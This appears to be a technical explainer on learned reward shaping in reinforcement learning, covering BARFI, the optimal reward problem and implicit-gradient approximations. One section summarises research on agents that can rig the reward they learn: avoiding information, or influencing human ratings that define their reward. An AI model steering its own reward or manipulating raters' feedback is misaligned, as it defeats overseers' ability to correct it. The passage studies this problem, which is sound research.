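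PIES guarantees only that the advice eventually stops influencing the agent's choices. To reach the best policy, the agent must still explore enough afterwards for its primary values to converge. If the advice has kept the agent away from the goal for the first $C$ episodes, it may know little more about the task than it did at the start. PIES also works by combining action values, so it can't be applied directly to REINFORCE. The published tests used only tables and linear functions.

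*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes replacing the fixed schedule with a bandit algorithm, which divides its trials between options according to how well each has performed so far. The agent's results on the task then help determine how much it relies on the advice, so the designer doesn't have to set this before training.

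## The bi-level objective: judging a reward by the policy it trains

A program can test a candidate reward by how well an agent trained on it does on the task. This is a bi-level problem because one optimization runs inside another. The inner loop trains a policy using only the candidate reward. The outer loop measures that policy's return on the primary reward and adjusts the candidate to raise that return.

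### The best reward for a limited learner

With unlimited experience and a perfect algorithm, no candidate could beat the primary reward, since the best policy under it is by definition the best policy for the task. But Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a real learner can do better on a task when it trains on a different reward. Their model is evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them hunger, pain and curiosity to act on. A fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole life, while the agent learns from a separate reward $r$. The optimal reward problem is to find the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

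$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{M\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\left[F(h)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate rewards, $M$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $h$ is the agent's lifetime history in it. $A(r)$ is the agent training on $r$, including its algorithm and settings, so the optimal reward depends on the learner as well as the task. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that if the candidates include a reward that copies fitness, an agent with the optimal reward has at least as high an expected fitness as the same agent with the copy.

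In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two randomly chosen corners. To eat, it must open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals in a 20,000-step life, but the agent can't earn any for the first 10,000 steps because the boxes are empty. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards with Q-learning. The table compares the best of them with the best reward that depends only on whether the agent has just eaten.

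| Situation | Best reward based only on eating | Best reward overall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | $-0.01$ | $-0.01$ |
| Hungry, otherwise | $-0.01$ | $-0.05$ |

The best reward gives the agent 0.04 more for opening a box than for other moments when it is hungry, even if the box is empty. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life learning to reach and open the boxes, and once food appeared it ate at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the eating-only reward had to learn all this after food appeared. It also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, while the other agent moved between the two boxes. Moving gives more meals because walking to the other box usually takes less time than waiting for the first to close.

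The right reward can be hard to guess. In the Hungry Thirsty task, the best reward penalized thirst by 0.04 per step, and Singh and colleagues found that only a narrow range of penalties around that value beat the best reward based only on eating.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to engineering, where the designer's goals take the place of fitness. Sorg's 2011 dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, studied reward design for such limited agents. The difficulty is the amount of computation the search takes. The boxes experiment averaged each of 54,000 rewards over 200 environments, for a total of 10.8 million simulated lives, not counting the different learning settings for each reward.

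### BARFI's objective

BARFI takes up the optimal reward problem with a narrower set of candidates, all built from the primary reward and the designer's heuristic. It also replaces exhaustive search with a gradient, an estimate of how a small change in the reward would change the trained policy's primary return. The objective is

$$\max_{\phi,\;\gamma_{\text{in}}}\;J\big(\theta(\phi,\gamma_{\text{in}})\big)-\lambda_\gamma\,\gamma_{\text{in}},\qquad \theta(\phi,\gamma_{\text{in}})=\text{Alg}(r_\phi,\gamma_{\text{in}}).$$

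Alg is the inner loop, which can be any algorithm that trains a policy. It takes the learned blend $r_\phi$ and a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{in}}$, and returns the policy parameters $\theta$. Gupta and colleagues assume it converges to one result for each blend. $J$ is the trained policy's return on $r_p$. The last term penalizes $\gamma_{\text{in}}$, which the outer loop adjusts along with $\phi$.

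The blend is

$$r_\phi=\phi_1+\phi_2\,r_p+\phi_3\,r_{\text{aux}}.$$

The two rewards and $\phi_1$ depend on the state and the action, while the weights $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ depend only on the state. The outer loop can therefore keep a heuristic in states where it helps and cancel it elsewhere. In a driving task, the outer loop could keep a reward for staying in the middle of the lane when the road is empty and remove that reward near a pedestrian.

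The term $\phi_1(s,a)$ does not multiply either reward. If it can take any form, it can represent any reward function by itself, and the heuristic only gives the search a better starting point. In most of their experiments, Gupta and colleagues let $\phi_1$ depend only on the state. For the simulated cheetah, they learned just one number each for $\phi_1$ and $\phi_3$ and fixed the weight on $r_p$ at 1.

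The outer loop has to score the policy with $r_p$. If it used $r_\phi$, it could set $\phi_1$ to a million in every state and get an enormous score from any policy.

### A penalty on looking ahead

$J$ measures only the finished policy, so a blend that trains it in ten episodes scores the same as one that takes ten thousand. Singh and colleagues' fitness function rewards fast learning directly because it covers the agent's whole lifetime. BARFI instead encourages it through the discount penalty. Without that penalty, many blends could tie for the best score, including one that ignores the heuristic.

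On the five-by-five grid, the goal is seven discounted steps away from the first move. If the agent trains on the goal reward alone, that reward is worth 93 at the start with $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0.99$, 0.8 with $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0.5$, and nothing with $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$. A sparse blend can therefore train a good policy only if $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ stays high, which incurs nearly the full penalty. A blend that immediately gives a higher reward for the right action works even at $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$, where there is no penalty. The penalty thus favours rewards that are both instructive and instantaneous, qualities that Gupta and colleagues look for in a heuristic.

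CartPole is an ideal case because its heuristic gives a reward for each push that agrees with a good controller. An agent with $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$ can copy the controller and balance the pole without considering any later reward. If the heuristic instead rewards pushes that disagree with the controller, a negative $\phi_3$ reverses its sign, so the agent is again rewarded for agreeing.

The grid's distance heuristic cannot work this way, because it depends only on the square the agent is leaving. If $\phi_1$ also depends only on that square, all four moves have the same blended reward wherever the goal is more than one move away. The agent then has to look at least one step ahead, no matter how strong the penalty is.

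### Two actions and a misleading bonus

A problem with one state, two actions and one-step episodes is enough to show how the outer loop works. The primary reward is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and a misleading heuristic gives 0 for the good action and 2 for the bad one. With a single weight $\phi$ on the heuristic, the blend $r_p+\phi\,r_{\text{aux}}$ gives 1 for the good action and $2\phi$ for the bad one.

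The inner loop maximizes the average blended reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, with a weight of 1. The resulting policy makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the good action has probability

$$p=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{2\phi}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2\phi)}}.$$

The policy's primary return is also $p$, since only the good action earns anything. The outer gradient is therefore

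$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=-2\,p\,(1-p).$$

Starting from the naive sum, $\phi=1$, and taking outer steps of size 1 gives the following values.

| Outer steps taken | $\phi$ | Probability of the good action | Outer gradient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | $-0.39$ |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | $-0.49$ |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.68 | $-0.43$ |
| 3 | $-0.32$ | 0.84 | $-0.27$ |
| 4 | $-0.59$ | 0.90 | $-0.18$ |

The weight falls below zero. At $\phi=0$ the agent trains on the primary reward alone, but it chooses the good action only 73 percent of the time because the entropy term favours variety. A negative weight turns the bonus into a penalty for the bad action, which offsets the entropy term. Here too, the best reward to train on differs from the reward that defines the task, because the learner is limited.

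The gradient is negative at every value of $\phi$, so the weight keeps falling, ever more slowly, unless something bounds it. For example, if the outer loop subtracts $\phi^2/8$ from its score, $\phi$ settles at about $-0.66$, where the good action has probability 0.91. Gupta and colleagues included a setting for a penalty on the reward's parameters. The best value they found was above zero for the grid and the simulated cheetah, but zero for CartPole and MountainCar.

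A bound matters more in tasks with many steps. Suppose the only route to the goal passes through a state with a misleading bonus. A slightly negative weight stops the agent from looping there, but a strongly negative one makes it avoid the state, so it never reaches the goal. The outer gradient would normally correct this, but it can't once no episode reaches the goal.

The entropy term also makes the gradient usable. Without it, the agent would always choose the action with the higher blended reward, so $J$ would be 0 for $\phi$ above 0.5 and 1 for $\phi$ below it. The gradient would then be zero on both sides, so the outer loop could not move $\phi$ away from 1.

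### Imitating an unbiased update

Gupta and colleagues argue that a learned reward can also make up for flaws in the inner algorithm. Their Property 2 concerns the factor $\gamma^t$ that REINFORCE usually drops. The exact gradient of the discounted return is

$$\Delta_\gamma=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\psi_t\,G_t\right].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a choice at step 200 should count for about 13 percent as much as a choice at the start, but the usual update gives them equal weight. This can lead to a worse policy when the same parameters control both choices.

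Property 2 states that some blend and some $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ make the usual update equal to the exact one. To prove it, Gupta and colleagues group the terms by state and action instead of by time. Let $\bar d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d_\gamma(s,a)$ be the same count with a visit at step $t$ counting only $\gamma^t$. Then

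$$\Delta_\gamma=\sum_{s,a}d_\gamma(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

With $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$, the usual update multiplies each $\psi$ by the immediate reward alone, so it equals $\sum_{s,a}\bar d(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)\,r_\phi(s,a)$. The two sums match if

$$r_\phi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)\,\frac{d_\gamma(s,a)}{\bar d(s,a)}.$$

This reward is the action's value, scaled down according to how late in the episode the agent tends to visit that state. If the agent visits a state only at step 3 and $\gamma=0.9$, the scaling factor is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

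Property 3 covers training on episodes that an older policy $\beta$ collected, as BARFI's inner loop does. The standard correction multiplies each reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the same actions to the older policy's. Over many steps these ratios can vary enormously, so many algorithms drop most of them. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable reward can replace the whole correction, provided $\beta$ has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. The formula is the same except that $\bar d$ counts the older policy's visits.

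In the two-action problem, suppose the older policy chose the good action 10 percent of the time and the current policy chooses it 50 percent of the time. The stored data contain a fifth as many good actions as the current policy would produce, so the reward for a good action must be 5 instead of 1. The bad action's reward stays at 0.

Once the current policy chooses the good action 90 percent of the time, the required reward is 9. The rewards in both proofs depend on the current policy, through its action values and the states it visits. BARFI holds the blend fixed while the inner loop makes many updates, so a reward that is exactly right for one update is generally wrong for the next. Properties 2 and 3 show that a suitable reward exists for each policy, but not that one fixed reward works throughout training.

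A fixed reward can still lead to the right final policy. Suppose $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$ and the reward equals the optimal action values. Then the best action has the highest reward in every state, whatever the current policy is. The updates would differ from the exact gradient, but a policy with separate parameters for each state could still reach the optimal policy. But the outer loop would first have to find those values, and the blend would have to be able to represent them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge both issues. A blend whose $\phi_1$ ignores the action sometimes cannot represent the required reward, as in the distance heuristic example.

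### How far the robustness goes

Gupta and colleagues write that their method ensures the optimization will not lead to unintended behaviour, but they have no theorem for this comparable to the one for potential-based shaping. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts affects the learner's stability.

Their objective does imply a weaker guarantee, similar to the one for the optimal reward. The candidates include the primary reward alone ($\phi_1=\phi_3=0$ and $\phi_2=1$). Let $\theta_p$ be the policy that Alg trains on it with discount factor $\gamma_p$, and let $\theta^*$ and $\gamma^*$ be the policy and discount factor at the outer loop's true maximum. Then

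$$J(\theta^*)\ge J(\theta_p)-\lambda_\gamma(\gamma_p-\gamma^*).$$

The blend's policy can be worse than $\theta_p$ only by what the outer loop saves on the discount penalty. This is not always negligible. On the grid, the best setting for $\lambda_\gamma$ was 4, so with $\gamma_p=0.99$ the possible loss is about 4 points out of 100. In MountainCar it was 0.25, and a successful episode earns only 1. A policy that fails almost a quarter of the time could then beat one that always succeeds, if its blend needed no look-ahead. (An appendix to the paper instead penalizes half the square of the discount factor, which with the same weight would halve these losses.)

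The guarantee also assumes that the outer loop finds the global maximum, but the loop follows noisy gradient estimates and may stop at a local one. If the inner algorithm learns nothing from a sparse primary reward, $J(\theta_p)$ is close to zero and the guarantee is weak.

A sparse primary reward also slows the outer loop. BARFI estimates the return on $r_p$ from fresh episodes, and in the main experiments it used three for each outer update. A random agent with eight moves on the five-by-five grid succeeds in about one episode in 940, so at that rate only about one update in 310 would contain a success. In all the others, the estimated effect of $\phi$ on the return is zero. The outer loop therefore cannot evaluate a heuristic until it brings the agent to the goal at least occasionally. A good heuristic does this, but one that keeps the agent circling the centre prevents the successes needed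 to show that it is a bad heuristic.

Meanwhile, with no primary reward in the data, only the discount penalty acts on the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{in}}$, pushing it down. If the agent later happens to reach the goal, the inner loop may discount future rewards too heavily to learn much from it.

The outer loop also inherits every mistake in $r_p$. If the designer of the two-action problem wrote the primary reward the wrong way round, and the heuristic favours the action they want, the calculation is the same. The outer loop reduces the probability of that action from 73 percent under the naive sum to 10 percent after four steps. In the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the penalty for a crash was often far too small. If such a reward served as $r_p$, and a heuristic for keeping a safe distance reduced the primary return, BARFI would tend to lower the heuristic's weight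 or make it negative, whereas the naive sum would keep some of its effect.

Whether the outer loop discounts return can affect which reward it learns. Gupta and colleagues calculated the outer return without discounting, so on the grid every route that reaches the goal scores 100. An agent that keeps collecting a bonus of 40 at the centre until it has just enough time left to walk to the goal therefore gets a perfect outer score, and reducing the bonus can't raise that score.

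### When an agent can influence its own reward

Another concern with learning a reward during training is that the agent might steer the process toward a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while maximizing it. It calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, which reward it ends up with, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not hold.

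The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child learns the same answer from either one, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say banker and the father doctor, the child can pick the career by picking the parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable but influenceable, because the child cannot improve the odds but still chooses which parent's answer determines the career.

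Unriggable processes can still fail badly. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose color is decided by a coin flip. The player is rewarded for a white win if it gets white, and for a black win if it gets black. Before the flip, the player can swap the two rewards. Each reward remains equally likely, but after a swap the player earns it by losing, which is much easier than winning.

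Armstrong and colleagues then trained Q-learning agents on a small grid version of the career example. The money, the stethoscope and the father are each one step from the start, the mother is two steps away, and each step gives a reward of -0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent uses the average of the two rewards. For comparison, a "counterfactual" agent uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. The agent's actions cannot change that answer, and they treat it as the correct reward.

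| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Correct score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | $-0.1$ | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin flips | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother is sure to say banker, the ordinary agent walks over to hear an answer it can already predict, even though going straight to the money would have been better under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy never makes a sacrifice like this if the process is unriggable, whereas every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its rewards. When both parents are sure to say doctor, the agent avoids asking so it can keep counting half the banker's reward.

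Most of this does not apply to BARFI if $r_p$ is fixed. The outer loop cannot raise its score by choosing a blend that is easy to earn, because the score does not include the blended return. The inner loop maximizes reward within an episode, and the blend changes only between episodes, so the agent cannot increase its reward by acting to change the blend. This second argument would not hold for an agent that learns continuously and plans across changes to its reward.

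The agent's behaviour still affects which blend the outer loop learns, because it determines the data. An agent that never leaves the centre of the grid provides no evidence about the goal. The result resembles that of the agent that asked neither parent, but it comes from missing data rather than an incentive to avoid learning.

The incentive returns if the primary reward can change during training, for example if it comes from a person's ratings or from a model that the designers keep updating on those ratings. The agent can then increase the primary return by influencing the ratings, and the outer loop would favour blends that train it to do so. Fixing $r_p$ prevents this, but the designer then cannot correct the reward during training. Armstrong and colleagues describe this trade-off more generally. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and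 an unriggable one requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance.

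## How BARFI computes the effect of a reward on the trained policy

BARFI calculates the effect of each reward parameter on the primary return using the policy it has already trained. It does this by implicit differentiation, which uses the equation that a solution satisfies to calculate how the solution changes when the equation's parameters change. The outer loop could also find the effect by changing a parameter slightly, training a new policy and measuring the difference in return, but that takes an extra training run for every parameter at every outer step.

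### The outer gradient

A change in $\phi$ affects the primary return only by changing the trained policy, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=v\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi},\qquad v=\frac{dJ}{d\theta}.$$

Here $v$ is the ordinary policy gradient on the primary reward, evaluated at the trained policy. The other factor is how the trained parameters $\theta$ shift when the reward changes. This is harder to compute because $\theta$ is the result of a whole training run.

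Let $\Delta(\theta,\phi)$ be the average inner update, meaning the policy gradient on the blend. Once training has converged, this update no longer moves the policy:

$$\Delta(\theta(\phi),\phi)=0.$$

If $\phi$ changes slightly and the inner loop trains to convergence again, the update is zero at the new policy too. The total change in $\Delta$ is therefore zero:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}}_{A}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}}_{H}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}=0.$$

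$A$ is the push that the changed reward gives to the old policy. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the push changes as the policy moves. The policy comes to rest where the two effects cancel, so

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}=-H^{-1}A\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=-v\,H^{-1}A.$$

If the heuristic has a single weight $\phi_3$, then $A$ is the heuristic's own policy gradient, because the blend changes by $r_{\text{aux}}$ for each unit of $\phi_3$. At a maximum of the inner objective, $H$ is negative, so $-H^{-1}$ is positive and converts this gradient into a change in the trained policy's parameters. Roughly, the outer loop raises a heuristic's weight when the heuristic moves the policy in a direction that also raises the primary return, and lowers it when the two directions conflict.

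The gradient for the discount factor has the same form. Gupta and colleagues replace $A$ with the effect of the discount factor on the inner update and then subtract the derivative of the discount penalty.

The two-action problem with the misleading bonus provides a check, since its outer gradient is already known to be $-2p(1-p)$. Give the policy one parameter $\theta$, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ as the probability of the good action. With the same blended rewards (1 and $2\phi$) and entropy term as before, the inner update is

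$$\Delta=p(1-p)\,(1-2\phi-\theta),$$

which is zero at $\theta=1-2\phi$. At that point the three parts of the formula are

$$v=p(1-p),\qquad H=-p(1-p),\qquad A=-2p(1-p),$$

and $-vH^{-1}A=-2p(1-p)$, as expected. Under the naive sum ($\phi=1$), $p$ is 0.27, $v$ is 0.197, $H$ is $-0.197$ and $A$ is $-0.393$, so the outer gradient is $-0.39$.

### Replacing the inverse with a short sum

With one policy parameter, $H$ is a single number. In general it has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters gives $H$ $10^{12}$ entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) notes that the number of operations needed for exact inversion grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A million parameters would take around $10^{18}$ operations at every outer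 step.

BARFI can compute $vH^{-1}$, a vector as long as $\theta$, from products $wH$, where $w$ is also a vector, so it never builds $H$ itself. To get such a product, the program takes the dot product of $w$ and $\Delta$, a single number, and differentiates it with respect to $\theta$. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of parameters, as it is for an ordinary gradient. The final multiplication by $A$ works the same way, except that the program differentiates with respect to $\phi$.

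The Neumann series turns these products into an approximate inverse. For a single number $a$ it is

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^3+\dots$$

For $a=0.5$, the inverse is 2. One term of the series gives 1, three terms give $1+0.5+0.25=1.75$, and five terms give 1.9375. The series converges to the inverse only when $a$ is between 0 and 2. For $a=3$, the running totals are 1, $-1$, 3, $-5$, which get further and further from the inverse, $1/3$.

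For a symmetric matrix, the same condition applies to each eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors along one particular direction. The eigenvalues of $H$ at a maximum are negative, so the series has to use $-H$, and they may be large, so it also needs a small scale factor $\eta$:

$$-H^{-1}\approx\eta\sum_{i=0}^{n}(I+\eta H)^i.$$

The full series converges if every eigenvalue of $-\eta H$ is between 0 and 2. Gupta and colleagues give the stricter range of 0 to 1 and suggest scaling by the largest eigenvalue to stay within it. In their experiments, they used a fixed $\eta$ of 0.0005 or 0.001 and $n=5$. Each of the five passes adds a term to the initial one, giving six terms in total.

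The accuracy of this approximation depends on eigenvalues that the BARFI paper does not report. With $\eta=0.0005$, an eigenvalue of 1,000 becomes 0.5 after scaling, and six terms recover 98 percent of its inverse. An eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.0005, and six terms recover only 0.3 percent. The true inverse would weight the flatter direction a thousand times as heavily as the steeper one, but the six-term series weights it only three times as heavily. The series diverges if an eigenvalue exceeds 4,000. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) also warns that the series can be unstable and that its scale factor must be set carefully.

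BARFI's published pseudocode has two sign errors. It applies the series to $H$ instead of $-H$ and omits the minus sign from the outer gradient. The errors almost cancel along nearly flat directions, but along steep ones the result can be far too large. The signs are correct in code that turns both objectives into losses to minimize, as PyTorch programs usually do.

These experiments also had little need for an approximation. The largest policy, for the simulated cheetah, had 17 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 units and 6 outputs. That is fewer than 800 parameters, and a computer can invert a matrix with one row and one column per parameter in under a second. Computation that grows only linearly with the number of parameters should matter for much larger policies, but Gupta and colleagues did not test any.

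### Smoothing the outer objective

A small change in a reward usually doesn't change the best policy, so the primary return, as a function of the reward, is flat with sudden jumps. This happens in the two-action problem without its entropy term. The derivation also fails in that case, because $\theta$ grows without converging and $H$ shrinks toward zero, where it has no inverse.

Gupta and colleagues smooth the objective by regularizing the inner loop. They either subtract an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, from the inner objective or add an entropy term to it. With the L2 penalty, the two-action policy settles where $p(1-p)(1-2\phi)=\lambda\theta$. The table gives the resulting probability of the good action.

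| Heuristic weight $\phi$ | No penalty | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.25$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

With a weak penalty, the slope is steep near 0.5 and small elsewhere. A stronger penalty spreads the slope out, so the outer loop can improve a bad starting weight, but it also makes the trained policy worse for any given blend. With $\lambda=0.25$, a policy trained on the primary reward alone chooses the good action only 70 percent of the time. The outer loop can offset this by making the blended rewards larger, which reduces the relative effect of the fixed penalty.

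The penalty also makes $H$ easier to invert. An ill-conditioned $H$ has eigenvalues close to zero, and inverting them greatly magnifies sampling noise in $v$. The L2 penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from every eigenvalue. If none was positive before, then with $\lambda=0.25$ the inverse can magnify noise by at most a factor of 4.

The best penalty weight was 0.25 on the grid and 1 in CartPole, but zero in MountainCar, so something else must have kept the outer gradient usable there. Perhaps stopping the inner loop after a few updates was enough, since a policy cannot change much in so few updates.

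### The training loop

BARFI first runs the initial policy for 30 to 150 warm-up episodes and stores them. The blend starts as the naive sum, so the heuristic has its full weight. The inner loop then trains the policy on the stored episodes, with one update per warm-up episode plus 15 more.

After that, the program repeats the following steps.

1. The current policy plays three fresh episodes. The program uses these, and only the primary reward, to estimate $v$.
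2. It estimates $H$ and $A$ from the older stored episodes, computes the outer gradient with five Neumann passes, and updates $\phi$ and the discount factor.
3. It adds the three fresh episodes to the store.
4. It makes 15 inner updates on the new blend, each using one stored episode, starting from the policy it already has.

Starting from the previous policy avoids most of the work of retraining, provided a small change in the blend changes the best policy only slightly. Smoothing makes such a small policy change more likely. Because the inner loop reuses stored episodes, it doesn't need to interact further with the environment.

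The discount factor starts at 0.99. The program computes it by passing a single stored number through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1 after every update. For the cheetah, Gupta and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed to isolate the effect of the reward weights.

The settings that performed best differed between tasks:

| Setting | Grid | CartPole | MountainCar | Cheetah |
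|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm-up episodes | 150 | 150 | 50 | 30 |
| Episodes the store can hold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Step size for the policy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000075 |
| Step size for $\phi$ | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.0025 |

### When the policy has not converged

The formula for the outer gradient is exact only where the inner update is zero, and 15 updates on single episodes will rarely reach that point. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the error is bounded if the inner loop ends close enough to its optimum, and that small changes to the blend should shift the optimum only slightly.

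Further from a maximum, the formula can have the wrong sign. Suppose the two-action policy currently takes the good action 88 percent of the time ($\theta=2$), but the blend is still the naive sum, and training on it would eventually lower that to 27 percent. At $\theta=2$, $v$ is 0.105 and $A$ is $-0.21$, but $H$ is $+0.135$ because the policy is far from a maximum. The formula gives $+0.16$, while the true gradient after convergence is $-0.39$. An outer loop using the exact inverse would therefore raise the weight of the misleading bonus.

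A short Neumann series avoids this mistake. With a small $\eta$, six terms sum to roughly $6\eta\,vA$, which is negative here, so the weight moves in the right direction. Truncating the series loses much of the information in $H$, but it also makes the estimate less sensitive to an $H$ evaluated at the wrong point.

Judging by the step sizes, the policy may have adapted too slowly on the cheetah to keep up with changes in the reward. The optimizer, Adam, typically moves each parameter by no more than about the step size per update, so fifteen inner updates can move a policy weight by roughly 0.001, while one outer update can move a reward parameter by 0.0025. Policy weights and reward parameters are not on the same scale, so this does not prove that the policy lagged behind, but BARFI hardly trained the policy to convergence before each change to the blend.

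### Training on old episodes

Even when the inner loop converges, it has another problem because it does not correct for the policies that collected its data. It multiplies the log-probability of each stored action by the discounted blended reward from that step on, then adds up the results. Actions that appear often in the stored data therefore count more, whether or not they are good.

Suppose a one-step problem has a blended reward of 1 for the good action and 0.5 for the bad one, and the stored policy chose the good action 10 percent of the time. With no penalty on $\theta$, the inner loop converges to a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to its stored frequency times its reward. This product is 0.1 for the good action and 0.45 for the bad one, so the trained policy picks the good action only 18 percent of the time, although its reward is twice as high.

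The outer loop can fix this by changing the blend, using the term $\phi_1$ to subtract 0.5 from both rewards. That leaves 0.5 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, so the inner loop learns to take the good action every time. The outer gradient pushes $\phi_1$ toward this change here because $v$ comes from fresh episodes and points toward the good action. This is a practical example of Property 3, that a suitable reward can replace the missing correction.

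The right repair depends on which episodes are in the store, and these change with every outer step. In CartPole the store held up to 10,000 episodes, so the warm-up episodes could influence training for a long time. In MountainCar it held only 50, and each outer step added three, so the warm-up episodes were all replaced after 17 steps. The episodes in a small store are closer to what the current policy would produce, but they give noisier estimates of $H$ and $A$.

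When a stored action has a negative total reward, the inner loop lowers its probability. Without L2 regularization, it can keep doing so indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, and the update then never reaches zero. This is another reason to include the regularization.

### Settings to tune

The published tables list 14 settings for BARFI and four for REINFORCE. The extra ten include the step sizes for $\phi$ and the discount factor, the penalties on both, the size of the store, the length of the warm-up and the two settings of the Neumann series.

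Gupta and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on the grid with the centre bonus, with 50 runs per value. The step sizes for the policy and $\phi$ had a large influence. The size of the penalties mattered less, although a larger discount penalty seemed to help. Five Neumann passes with three fresh episodes usually worked well. This test covered only one small task, and the best store size and warm-up length differed enough on other tasks that a designer with a new task would probably need to search again.

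The experiments took about 15 to 16 CPU years in total, where one CPU year is one processor thread running for a year. The search for settings also required many complete training runs scored on the primary reward. These runs are easy to do in a simulator, but on a physical robot each one would take significant time and wear down the hardware.

### Differentiating through every inner update

The need for convergence disappears if the program follows the effect of $\phi$ through the training itself. Each inner update with step size $\alpha$ changes the policy from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\Delta(\theta_k,\phi)$. Differentiating this gives

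$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\phi}=(I+\alpha H_k)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\phi}+\alpha A_k,$$

where $H_k$ and $A_k$ are the values of $H$ and $A$ at step $k$. The effect from earlier updates carries over, and the current update adds its own. The result is the exact derivative of the policy the inner loop produced, converged or not, for the updates the program includes.

Gupta and colleagues built such a version, BARFI unrolled, which must store every intermediate policy to work backward from the final return. According to Lorraine and colleagues, memory for this kind of method grows with the number of policy parameters times the number of inner updates, while the Neumann method needs space only for the final parameters and the settings being tuned. With a million policy parameters and 15 updates, unrolling stores 15 million numbers instead of one million.

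Gupta and colleagues measured compute time and memory for the unrolled version and for BARFI with one, three and five Neumann passes, while increasing the number of inner updates. They recommend against unrolling because its compute requirements grow with the number of updates. They also object that unrolling methods often differentiate through only one or a few updates, which may not show where training would end up, whereas an implicit gradient describes the end point directly.

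That advantage is smaller when the series is short. Lorraine and colleagues proved that unrolling $k$ gradient steps from a converged solution gives the same result as using $k$ Neumann terms. BARFI's six terms therefore measure where the policy would go in six more steps of size $\eta$, and with $\eta=0.0005$ that may be far short of the new optimum. BARFI still saves memory because it reuses one policy instead of storing the policy at each step.

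A short series can still be good enough. Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier together with a network that altered its training images, treating that network's 6,659 parameters as settings to tune. Test accuracy was 92.6 percent without tuning, 94.1 percent with only the first term of the series, 94.6 percent with three terms, and 94.7 percent with three unrolled steps. Most of the gain came from the first term. But the classifier learned from a fixed set of labelled images, whereas BARFI estimates $v$ from three episodes, so noise is likely to limit BARFI more.

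### Avoiding the Hessian

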